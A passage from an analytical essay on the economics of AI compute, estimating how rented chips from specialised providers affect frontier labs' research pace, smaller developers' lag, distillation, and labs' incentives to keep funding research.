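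They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and published it in September, before METR's finding, so the current figure may well be higher. Below the threshold, progress would gradually slow if compute and staff stopped growing, and labs would still need their suppliers to keep building. Above it, labs could keep accelerating for a while on the machines they had, though they could still run short of one of the inputs. The possible bottlenecks Cunningham and colleagues list include human labour, data, and compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training.

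For labs whose research compute quadruples every year, a 10 per cent rise is probably worth about half a month of progress, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 0.8 months. The upper end assumes that nearly all progress comes from growth in compute, and the lower end that the research elasticity is low or AI has made progress much faster for other reasons. For small rises, the gain is proportional, so 1 per cent more compute is worth about a day and a half. If the labs' own growth slowed to a doubling each year and compute still drove most progress, these gains would be up to twice as large.

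## What rented compute does for developers behind the frontier

If CoreWeave's customer mix is typical, about half of specialised providers' compute goes to customers other than frontier labs. Start-ups, universities, open-weight developers and Chinese labs rent part of that half. Their use of it doesn't add directly to frontier research, but smaller developers might invent methods that frontier labs adopt, or hire away those labs' researchers.

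### Voltage Park and the problem of credit

Voltage Park set out to buy chips specifically for small developers. Cherney and Tong (2023), in *Crypto billionaire's nonprofit buys $500 million of AI data center chips*, reported that it had 24,000 H100s and belonged to the Navigation Fund, a nonprofit that Jed McCaleb had financed with a cryptocurrency fortune. Any profit would go to the fund. In its launch statement, Voltage Park complained that many providers made customers lease large clusters for several years, when small companies often needed only a few machines. It promised short leases and hourly billing. Its early customers included the start-up Imbue.

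Voltage Park's charitable ownership did not make its chips free to use, though it later gave American researchers one million H100-hours through a National Science Foundation programme. That is equivalent to running 114 chips for a year, or about 0.5 per cent of its original fleet. In January 2026 the company merged with Lightning AI, a commercial cloud platform, in a deal that valued the two at over $2.5 billion, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Lightning AI reported owning more than 36,000 GPUs and having over 400,000 users, which is fewer than one GPU for every ten users.

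Voltage Park's 24,000 H100s equalled 6 per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 and 1.4 per cent a year later. Voltage Park would have had to more than quadruple its fleet in 2025 to keep its customers in the same position relative to OpenAI.

Small developers also struggle to get credit. Raghuram and Xu (2026), in *Investing in Volta*, point out that start-ups typically have funding for only 18 months, so they can't sign the five-year contracts that lenders want. They therefore rely on short-term capacity, and large technology companies bought up much of that in 2026. Raghuram and Xu work for a16z, which has invested in Volta. Volta is a new provider that arranges the financing itself so that start-ups can rent compute. But its first big project, 133 megawatts in Norway on a $10 billion contract, is apparently for Anthropic, which signed a six-year deal of that size with Volta (Stanciuc,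 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*). Even a provider that wants to serve start-ups may need a contract with a frontier lab to get started.

Cohere, a smaller model developer behind the frontier, signed a five-year cloud contract worth $525.6 million, according to Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal*. This comes to $12,000 an hour, enough to rent 4,000 H100s at $3 an hour each.

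American export controls limit which chips Chinese labs can buy. Labs could get round this by renting chips abroad until the rules on remote use changed in November. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), an automatically generated item, reports that Nvidia also requires at least 51 per cent of the service under new overseas cloud contracts to go to customers outside China. If that is right, a provider with 10,000 chips under such a contract could rent at most 4,900 to Chinese customers. Nvidia also plans location checks for specialised providers outside the United States, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Those checks should make smuggling harder, but a chip's location doesn't show who is using it over the internet.

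### What a few thousand chips can do

A rough calculation shows how far these clusters are from frontier scale. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that, or about 400 trillion. Then

**training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × 400 trillion per second)**

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its reasoning model R1, and speculatively guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. If frontier training runs have grown about 4.5-fold a year since o1, a leading run in late 2026 would need around 8 × 10²⁶ operations.

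| H100s rented | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | Possible frontier run, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 years | 32 years | 630 years |
| 1,000 | 3.8 months | 3.2 years | 63 years |
| 5,000 | 23 days | 7.6 months | 13 years |
| 24,000 | 5 days | 48 days | 2.6 years |

A start-up with 1,000 chips could repeat R1's training in about four months if it already knew exactly what to do, but the experiments needed to find that out would take much longer. In theory, Voltage Park's whole fleet could have trained o1 in seven weeks, but the company planned to spread its chips over three states.

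Running somebody else's model is far easier than training one near the frontier. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1.1 terabytes at one byte each. Sixteen H100s have just enough memory to hold them, and cost about $47 an hour to rent at the late-November price. A small company that can't train anything close to the frontier can still run and adapt a model a few months behind it.

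Universities can do useful work on specialised models. In 2021 a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, which predicts protein shapes, within seven months of Google DeepMind releasing AlphaFold 2. The team trained it for four weeks on 64 older Nvidia chips, using about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2, by Epoch AI's estimate. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on the main accuracy measure, against 90 for AlphaFold 2.

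### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether a lab with a tenth of a frontier lab's compute could keep up by using that compute more efficiently. The ratio is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Epoch AI concludes that invention, if anything, favours the rich labs, and notes that reasoning models and modern language models built on the Transformer design came from OpenAI and Google. Leaders can test many more ideas, and some inventions save proportionally more compute in larger models. Leaders also pay junior researchers more, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A lab behind the frontier might still out-invent the leaders, because scarcity pushes researchers to look for savings and a failed experiment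 wastes less compute when the training run is small. DeepSeek, for example, developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it writes, and GRPO, a way to train models by trial and error that uses less compute.

Copying a method is quicker than discovering it. Several labs released reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less training compute. But a follower that learned a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving their own models in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also still spend heavily on experiments, so copying hasn't saved them most of the cost of research. Leaders can copy followers just as easily, especially when the followers publish their models.

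The most promising method is to train on a stronger model's answers, which developers loosely call distillation. DeepSeek's researchers trained several of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models on about 800,000 answers from R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 62.1 per cent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. R1 scored 97.3 and 71.5 per cent. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 33.8 per cent on GPQA.

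This is the kind of work that a small rented cluster can do. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass of the larger model through the data needs 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations. Sixty-four H100s would finish in a little over eight hours, for roughly $1,600. (The bill leaves out failed attempts, the cost of producing R1's answers, and Alibaba's much larger cost of training Qwen in the first place.)

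Those scores overstate the benefits of distillation, because it can save much more compute on a narrow test than on a broad range of tasks. Based on broader evidence, Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, although GPT-5-mini is worse at recalling facts. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude.

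Epoch AI estimates that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. It calls this a weak guess, which seems fair because the evidence on different models has so little in common. Leading developers could also cut off the model outputs that distillation relies on by keeping their best models private or selling them only to selected customers.

### How far behind open-weight models are

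Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December 2026. Kimi scored 337 on an index that combines many tests, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about three months earlier. The best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

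The lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score. It grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out in November. The measure excludes models that labs have built but not released, so the leaders' true advantage is probably longer.

How far open models appear to trail the frontier depends partly on the test. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general capabilities index, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer one in cybersecurity. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private figure probably better reflects how the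 models handle unfamiliar work. The lag also depends on which frontier model is used for comparison. DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o on a SemiAnalysis composite in December 2024, with 94.1 points against 95.5, but OpenAI had already released o1.

A lag of a few months is roughly what we would expect from Epoch AI's analysis. With training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year and algorithms adding another 3.5-fold, effective compute at the frontier grows nearly 16-fold. For a follower with the same algorithms,

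**lag in months = 12 × ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(16)**

If each doubling of training compute is worth three months, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute lags by ten months. If distillation makes up for a factor of three in compute, the lag falls to about five months. DeepSeek-R1, with perhaps a tenth of o1's training compute, came out 130 days after it. A follower that doubled its training compute by renting would cut its lag by three months. This is a big gain for the follower, but it would not bring the leader's next model forward.

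### Whether small budgets eventually suffice

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, are much more optimistic about small developers. They start from a scaling law for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

**loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)**

C is effective training compute. The loss can't fall below 1.7, and each doubling of C removes only about a tenth of the loss above that floor. The analysis then compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times as much each year. For both developers, better chips and algorithms increase the effective compute a dollar buys about fourfold a year.

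With these numbers, the gap in loss peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten, when the big developer is spending over 300,000 times as much. With an older estimate of the scaling law, the gap peaks after about ten years. But the small developer's lag in time keeps growing, and in year ten its model is only as good as the big developer's was in year five. The gap in loss narrows because the later improvements are tiny, and a user might not notice them.

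Gundlach and colleagues found the evidence on training budgets inconclusive. Using parameter counts as a rough stand-in for training compute, they saw a gap that was constant or growing. They found clearer evidence of convergence when they compared the best model available at a fixed low price per token with the best model overall. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to today's leading models, which learn by trial and error or from synthetic data and so can go beyond imitating human text.

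A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that whether small-budget models catch up with the leaders depends on the measure. They eventually converge on any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored out of 100, but if the measure has no maximum, they catch up only if it grows extremely slowly with compute. Suppose a leader's model fails at 0.1 per cent of the steps in a task and a follower's at 0.2 per cent. The two perform almost identically on a single step, but the leader's model has an even chance of finishing 693 steps in a row, while the follower's has an even chance of finishing only 347.

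Recent data on long tasks fit a continuing gap between open and closed models better than they fit convergence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind on task length, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. It also reports that task length has been doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. The gap could close if that continued, but this seems doubtful. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed labs will pull ahead by training directly on their users' feedback, which developers that give their models away mostly don't see.

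Gundlach's argument and Epoch AI's conclusion can both be right, because a small developer may soon have a model good enough for most office work but still be months behind the frontier on the problems that matter most for AI research.

### What comes back to the frontier

Developers behind the frontier help the leading labs most directly by publishing their methods. DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention (MLA) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which any leading lab could use. The labs rarely disclose how they train their models, so it is hard to tell whether they have adopted either method. It also isn't clear that rented chips contributed to either one.

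Leaders probably gain little from the extra compute that followers rent. If followers contribute a tenth of shared algorithmic progress (a made-up share), then at the growth rates above their methods would be worth about 17 days of frontier progress each year. If extra rented compute made followers 10 per cent more productive, the leaders would gain less than two days a year. A breakthrough as important as reasoning models would be worth far more. Several cheap attempts in different places might be more likely to find one than another experiment at OpenAI, although reasoning models themselves came from a leader.

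Developers behind the frontier can reach it with rented compute, since OpenAI and Anthropic both rent nearly all of theirs. A small cluster might let a new team produce results that attract large investments. Imbue's chief executive said Voltage Park supplied it with compute much faster than other providers could have, yet neither Imbue nor Cohere had joined the five frontier labs by the end of 2026. Moonshot came closest in Raschka's data. SpaceXAI, the newest of the five, reached the frontier with a huge data centre of its own. No start-up seems to have gone from a modest rented cluster to the frontier in 2025 or 2026, and the money required makes this harder each year.

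Start-ups could slow the leading labs by renting chips the labs would otherwise use. The difference between f and f₀ in the formula for the labs' gain already includes this effect, so subtracting it again would count it twice. Any one company uses relatively few chips. Cohere's 4,000 H100s, for example, would be 0.2 per cent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Staff may matter more. In Tadepalli's formula, a lab that loses 1 per cent of its researchers needs about 1.2 per cent more research compute to maintain its pace of software progress. People who leave to start companies are probably better than average, and the prospect of renting chips makes leaving easier. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller developers such as Mistral, but Epoch AI notes that they also move the other way, particularly from universities into industry. Meta's hiring spree in 2025 suggests that a leading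 lab is at greater risk of losing researchers to another rich company than to a start-up with a few thousand rented GPUs.

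## Whether commoditised compute would make frontier labs cut research

A lab pays for research because it expects a better model to earn more than the research costs. Cheap rented compute lowers the cost of each experiment, but it may also help rivals match the result sooner, which would reduce the better model's earnings. Labs would cut research only if the lost earnings outweighed the savings on experiments.

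People who talk about commoditised compute may have quite different situations in mind:

- Chips become interchangeable and cheap. A lab can rent the same machines from many providers for little more than they cost to run.
- Models become interchangeable. Customers notice little difference between the newest model and a slightly older one, so a better model earns little.
- Compute no longer gives anyone an edge. Every lab gets the same results from it, perhaps because discoveries spread at once, and a lab that spends more can't pull ahead.

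Cheap chips by themselves give a lab reason to do more research, since it gets more experiments for its money. Labs have less reason to do research if their models are interchangeable or they lose any edge, but cheap chips don't necessarily lead to either. A follower that doubles its training compute might cut its lag by about three months, but it would still need ideas and people who can apply them. Even if two labs have identical chips and equally good researchers, and so get equal returns on compute, either can still get ahead by buying more chips.

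*Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* (Kannegieter, 2025) describes a commoditised market for models as one in which no company can keep a lead in performance. Two months after DeepSeek released R1, Kannegieter thought this had not happened yet but could if open models caught up with closed ones or rival labs kept matching each other. Profits would then move to companies that build applications on the models and to hardware suppliers.

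### Profit as the reason to invent

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that firms innovate to earn temporary monopoly profits, which last until others copy the invention. If others could copy it immediately, there would be no such profits and few firms would pay for the work. Schumpeter also thought that a few spectacular prizes motivate many people who will end up with little or nothing. This describes investors in AI labs fairly well.

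Kenneth Arrow seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He found that an inventor who licenses an invention to a competitive industry has more to gain than a monopolist who is safe from new entrants.

Suppose customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P dollars, and an invention cuts the cost of a unit from $60 to $50. In a competitive industry the price is $60 and customers buy 40 units. An inventor with exclusive rights can charge producers $10 for each unit and collect $400. A monopolist earns $400 before the invention by selling 20 units at $80. Afterwards it sells 25 units at $75 and earns $625, so it gains only $225. The monopolist has less reason to invent because the new profit partly replaces profit it already had.

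Arrow's comparison assumes that nobody can copy the invention. If every producer in the competitive industry copied it on the first day, the price would fall to $50 and the inventor would collect nothing. If the $400 were a year's income and copying took three months, the inventor would collect about $100. Arrow himself expected markets to spend too little on research because information costs much less to copy than to produce.

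The two economists therefore disagree less than they seem to. Companies have more reason to develop a better product when competition over the current one is tough, but less reason if rivals can quickly copy the better one. For AI labs, how soon rivals can match the next model matters more than how many companies sell good models now. In early December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one, a short lead but long enough to earn a lot of money.

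### When competition raises research and when it lowers it

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines these two effects in a model where two firms share each market and are either level or one step apart. The made-up figures below show the effect of tougher competition between level firms.

| Yearly profit | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | $50 billion | $50 billion |
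| Level with the rival | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| One step behind | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from pulling ahead | $30 billion | $45 billion |
| Gain from catching up | $20 billion | $5 billion |

Tougher competition gives evenly matched firms more reason to do research, because pulling ahead would let them escape a market in which neither earns much. It gives a firm that is behind less reason, because catching up would only earn it a share of that market's low profits.

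As competition increases, total research first rises and then falls, because the effect depends on how often firms are level. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to pull ahead, so they stay level for a long time and more competition raises research. When competition is already strong, one firm soon pulls ahead. Most markets then have a leader and a discouraged follower, and more competition lowers research.

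Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in the patents of 311 British companies between 1973 and 1994, using profit margins to measure competition. Hashmi (2013) later found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data, so the turning point is not a reliable guide to any particular industry.

OpenAI and Anthropic look fairly level, so by this reasoning a squeeze on their profits should push both to do more research. It would be more likely to discourage a smaller developer whose best hope is to catch up. However, the 2005 model fits AI badly in one respect. It assumes that a leader's old technology leaks to the follower as soon as the leader takes another step, so the leader does no research, whereas real leaders in AI do an enormous amount.

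### A research contest between labs

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that buy compute at a set price and compete for a prize. Each lab divides its compute between performance and safety. The paper mainly studies how the price of compute affects safety, and it solves the full model numerically because there is no simple solution. The simplified version below, which is not in the paper, leaves out safety and has a short formula.

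Each of n labs buys an amount X of compute at price c. Its performance is X^β, where β is the percentage by which performance rises when compute rises by 1 per cent. A lab's chance of winning a prize worth V is its performance divided by the total performance of all the labs. Lab i therefore expects to gain

**V × X_i^β ÷ (X_1^β + … + X_n^β) − c × X_i**

The lab keeps buying compute until one more unit adds only c to its expected winnings. When all the labs are equal, one more unit adds βV(n − 1) ÷ (n²X). Setting this equal to c gives

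**X = βV(n − 1) ÷ (n²c)**

The table uses a prize of $100 billion, a β of 0.5 and a price of $20,000 for an H100e running for a year.

| Case | Compute per lab (H100e) | Total compute (H100e) | Spending per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 625,000 | 1.25 million | $12.5 billion |
| Two labs, compute at half the price | 1.25 million | 2.5 million | $12.5 billion |
| Two labs, half the price and half the prize | 625,000 | 1.25 million | $6.25 billion |
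| Three labs | 556,000 | 1.67 million | $11.1 billion |
| Five labs | 400,000 | 2 million | $8 billion |

If the price of compute halves, each lab buys twice as much and spends the same amount. If the prize halves too, each lab buys only as much compute as it did before. Going from two labs to three cuts each lab's compute by 11 per cent but raises the total by a third.

Cheaper compute therefore reduces the amount of compute used for research only if it cuts the prize for successful research by a larger percentage than it cuts the price of compute. If rents halved and copying then took 30 per cent off the prize, labs would spend 30 per cent less on research and still have 40 per cent more chips for it. Someone could correctly predict that labs will spend less on research but be wrong to infer that its pace will slow.

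Widely sold compute may also even out the prices rival labs pay. Suppose one of two labs gets chips at a quarter of its rival's price. Each lab spends $11.1 billion, and the one with cheaper chips buys four times as many, performs twice as well and wins two-thirds of the time. If both paid the same price, each would spend $12.5 billion, because extra effort is worth more in a close contest. In this example, equal prices increase the labs' spending, contrary to the claim.

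The formula assumes that labs can buy as many chips as they want at the going price. If the supply is fixed, they can't all double their compute, and a smaller prize would mostly lower the price of renting chips until other customers took some of them.

It also keeps the number of labs fixed. Jensen and colleagues point out that their own model doesn't let labs enter or fully leave the competition, and leaving is the most drastic way to cut research. Suppose each of five labs also has to spend $10 billion on staff and other costs to take part. With a $100 billion prize, each expects $12 billion after paying for compute, so all five stay. If the prize halves, each expects only $6 billion, and two labs have to leave before the other three can cover their costs. Total spending on research compute then falls from $40 billion to $16.7 billion, compared with $20 billion if all five had stayed.

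### More labs, or shared findings

In the simple contest, a new rival makes each lab buy less compute. Gan finds the reverse in a model where labs race for a prize while a catastrophe, which becomes more likely as they go faster, could wipe out all their stakes. Each lab chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research. In the main example two labs choose 11 per cent, three choose 50 per cent and four choose 95 per cent, the highest share the model allows. (Gan picked the settings so that three labs would choose 50 per cent.)

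The difference comes from who bears the downsides of speed. In the simple contest, a lab pays for all of its own chips however many rivals it has. In Gan's model, the main downside is the added danger, and with four labs, each counts only a quarter of the danger it creates. A new lab also gives the others one more competitor to take the prize from.

This result assumes that an extra lab doesn't raise the industry's total risk when research shares stay the same. If each new lab adds its own risk, a lab's incentive to race is strongest with three labs and falls slightly with a fourth.

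Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the whole industry and increase the danger. The labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In the example, research falls to 0.06 per cent of compute, and reaching an AI that outperforms top experts takes 69 months instead of 18.

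The 0.06 per cent figure is far too extreme to use as a forecast. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed and leaves customers' payments out of the labs' aims. The labs therefore slow down to survive, not because research has become unprofitable. The figure is still the purest example of compute giving no lab an edge. In a milder example, where a head start improves a lab's odds half as much as in the main one, three labs put about 8 per cent of their compute into research.

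Rented compute could lead frontier labs to do more research if it brings in new competitors, or less if it mainly helps followers copy them and shortens their head start. So far it has probably done more to help followers copy. But Gan's slowdown requires complete and immediate publication. A delay of a few months restores some of the competition, and labs keep much of their research private.

### Who keeps the money

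The economic case against the labs is that a better model may benefit the world but earn its developer little. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, argue that customers can switch models by changing a setting, whereas Facebook's users can't easily leave because their friends are there. Cheap open-weight models also limit what labs can charge. When they wrote, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. They add that most organisations need to reorganise their work more than they need a model six months newer.

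This is a good argument for thin profits but a poor one for less research. Garicano and Saa-Requejo themselves write that labs "cannot stop and harvest" because rivals would catch up, and they expect labs to put every dollar they earn into the next training run. Their precedent is EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s and put its revenue back into staying ahead. EMI kept up its research even as its lead became less valuable, until the money ran out and it needed rescuing by 1980.

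They also doubt that the hardware is becoming a commodity, though renting it out may be a commodity business. They cite a SemiAnalysis projection that AI chips' share of TSMC's 3-nanometre output would rise from 9 per cent in 2025 to 60 per cent in 2026 and 90 per cent in 2027. Nvidia and the hyperscalers have contracts for that output which a newcomer could not match for years.

Easy switching doesn't make models interchangeable. It lets a lab with a clearly better model win customers quickly and makes a lab that falls behind lose them just as quickly, so labs still have reason to do research. Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models were weaker relative to OpenAI's, although the season and customers' concerns about data retention may also have contributed.

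One reader of the essay replied that Chinese open models seemed to be falling further behind in independent tests, and suspected that their developers had published inflated scores. Another objected to the recommendation that Europe and other middle powers pay for a shared open model, asking why they should spend public money to enter the business of selling models if it is so unprofitable. The proposal makes more sense as a way of holding prices down than as a business, because the shared model would stay slightly behind the frontier. If it worked, it would reduce the potential profits of the labs ahead of it.

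The essay concedes that a lab may learn from its users, as Google did from people's searches, and that this could help it keep a lead in fields such as coding. It also makes an exception for the extreme case of a model that improves itself. In *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, the blogger thomaaaskirk similarly argues that the market could become close to winner-take-all if a lab keeps its best model private and uses it to build the next one. Customers' willingness to pay for small improvements would then matter much less, because the lab would want the better model for its own research.

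In thomaaaskirk's view, labs will compete on capability only while progress is fast. If progress slows, distilled models catch up and prices fall towards the cost of the compute that runs them. In this account, slow progress causes commoditisation rather than resulting from it. But the two could reinforce each other, since a lab with thin margins has less money for the research that might get it ahead again.

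### What the labs have spent

The two largest independent labs have greatly increased their spending while followers stayed within months of them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You).

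These totals include compute for customers, but research spending rose too. OpenAI's rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to roughly $8 billion in 2025, if research took half of the 2025 total. OpenAI would spend less on research in 2026 than in 2025 only if research fell below about 16 per cent of the planned $50 billion. Anthropic's spending on everything except serving paying customers roughly tripled from an average half-year in 2025 to the first half of 2026.

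The 2025 figures are the better test because GPU rents fell for most of that year, whereas compute was scarce in 2026. OpenAI spent more on research in 2025, when chips were cheap and rivals were close. This is strong evidence that such conditions don't soon make labs cut research, though labs might have spent even more if nobody had been able to follow them so closely.

Investors cover frontier labs' losses because they expect large profits later. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from Cape Fear Advisors, cites accounts, reported rather than filed, that show OpenAI with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. OpenAI spent more on compute than it received from customers. Epoch AI notes that late in 2025 Anthropic was projecting a loss of $5.2 billion for the year, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. If investors stopped expecting large profits,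 research spending could fall abruptly even while sales were growing.

Sales have so far given frontier labs little reason to cut research. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two labs combined. Several of the six are only months behind in capability, so a short lead seems to be worth a lot. But part of the revenue gap reflects lower Chinese prices and foreign customers' reluctance to use Chinese suppliers. Revenue also understates how many people use a cheap model.

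Margins on inference are also far too wide for a commodity. SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38 per cent to more than 70 per cent, and later put it above 85 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, as R&D World reported.

Anthropic's third quarter showed signs of pressure, though. The revenue and profit figures come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The compute figures come from Sacra, and the second-quarter figure is calculated from the ratio of revenue to compute for that quarter.

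| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Compute and infrastructure | about $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Price cuts on new models and discounts to customers reduced revenue by about $600 million, roughly 5 per cent of the previous quarter's total. Competitors' lower prices probably explain some of that. The company said expensive short-term compute reduced its margin more than the cuts and discounts did, and a charge of about $2 billion for matching employees' donations led to an operating loss. Compute spending still rose by about 77 per cent, much faster than revenue. A lab that had decided research was no longer profitable would be unlikely to have rented expensive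 chips at that rate, unless nearly all of them were for customers.

If full commoditisation had forced Anthropic to serve its customers at the cost of the compute they used, it would have lost nearly $14 billion of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. It would have had no revenue left to pay for its other compute, which cost at least $6.5 billion. Its $146.6 billion of cash, investments and available credit would cover about two years of payments at the rate it expects for the twelve months to September 2027, but investors would probably lose patience sooner.

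Long contracts would delay the cuts. Kahn warns that Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers could squeeze its margins if demand slows. But a lab that must pay for its chips either way saves nothing by taking them from its researchers. If customers left, the cheapest use for the spare machines might well be more research, at least until the lab sublet them, ended the contracts that allow early termination, or could no longer pay. A collapse in the price of models could therefore raise research compute before lowering it.

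High rents can also draw chips away from research, as they may have done when SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. SpaceX had struggled to use the site well, so it gave up less research than a site of that size could support. Even so, lower rents would have made the deal less attractive.

### Evidence that would support the claim

Better evidence of a cut would be a drop in the amount of research compute, measured in H100e, at a lab that could have afforded more. A fall in research's share would not be enough, since OpenAI's fell in 2025 while its research compute grew. Dollar figures alone could also mislead, because a lab may spend less only because chips have become cheaper.

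Prices should change before labs cut research. If models are becoming interchangeable, the price gap between the best model and one a few months older should shrink, margins on inference should fall towards zero, and a lab that releases a clearly better model should gain few customers from it. In late 2026, only early signs of this were visible, in discounts and price cuts.

Comparing research cuts across fields would help separate copying from other causes. Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity, for example, than on general tests. If labs cut research first in fields where followers are closest, and maintained it where followers are further behind, commoditisation would be a likely explanation. Cuts in all fields at once would look more like a shortage of money.

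Labs might also do less research for reasons unrelated to copying. If they agreed to slow down together, as Anthropic's chief executive has urged, research could fall while models were still highly profitable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute, which would make it much easier to check whether research had fallen. It also warns that Anthropic's own numbers would probably change under such an agreement.

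Figures from a single lab could also mislead. If one of three equal labs in the simple contest quit, each of the other two would buy 12.5 per cent more compute, but the total would fall by a quarter. A lab that quit because it couldn't keep up would appear to have quit because of commoditisation, even if the prize for the remaining labs had not shrunk.

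## A worked estimate for one gigawatt

Suppose a specialised provider switches on one gigawatt of AI chips at the end of 2025, slightly more than CoreWeave's whole active fleet at the time. Under mid-range assumptions, frontier labs reach their next milestones about eight and a half days sooner. If the gigawatt comes online a year later, when the labs are much larger, the gain is only about two days.

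### The inputs

OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts held about 1.743 million H100e at the end of 2025, so

**1.743 million ÷ 1.9 ≈ 917,000 H100e per gigawatt**

Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident that OpenAI's figure refers to power reaching the computing equipment, partly because OpenAI would otherwise have surprisingly little compute, just over 1 million H100e. This section measures its gigawatt the same way. According to Epoch AI, a lab with a million H100e could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

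The five frontier labs had about 6.127 million H100e between them. If they used half of it for research, their research compute was about 3.06 million H100e. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research in 2025 and Anthropic used closer to 60 per cent, but the other three labs have published nothing comparable.

A value of 0.4 is reasonable for f₀, the share of the same chips that labs would have used under another owner. The labs used 38 per cent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025 and took about 44 per cent of that year's increase. The research share of the extra chips, r, is 0.5, and the labs' research compute quadruples every year.

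### Three cases

The cases differ in the additional share, a, and the frontier share, f. In the middle case, 30 per cent of the capacity is additional and labs use half of the total. The provider therefore gives the labs 0.5 × 917,000 = 459,000 H100e. Without the provider, 70 per cent of the chips would have run elsewhere and labs would have used 40 per cent of those, or 257,000. The labs gain the difference of 202,000, of which 101,000 go to research, or 3.3 per cent of 3.06 million. At fourfold annual growth, the labs would have added 3.3 per cent in 8.5 days anyway.

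| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional share, a | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Frontier share, f | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Labs' H100e from these chips, with the provider | 183,000 | 459,000 | 917,000 |
| Labs' H100e from these chips, without it | 330,000 | 257,000 | 0 |
| Labs' gain | −147,000 | 202,000 | 917,000 |
| Part that goes to research | −73,000 | 101,000 | 459,000 |
| Change in research compute | −2.4% | +3.3% | +15.0% |
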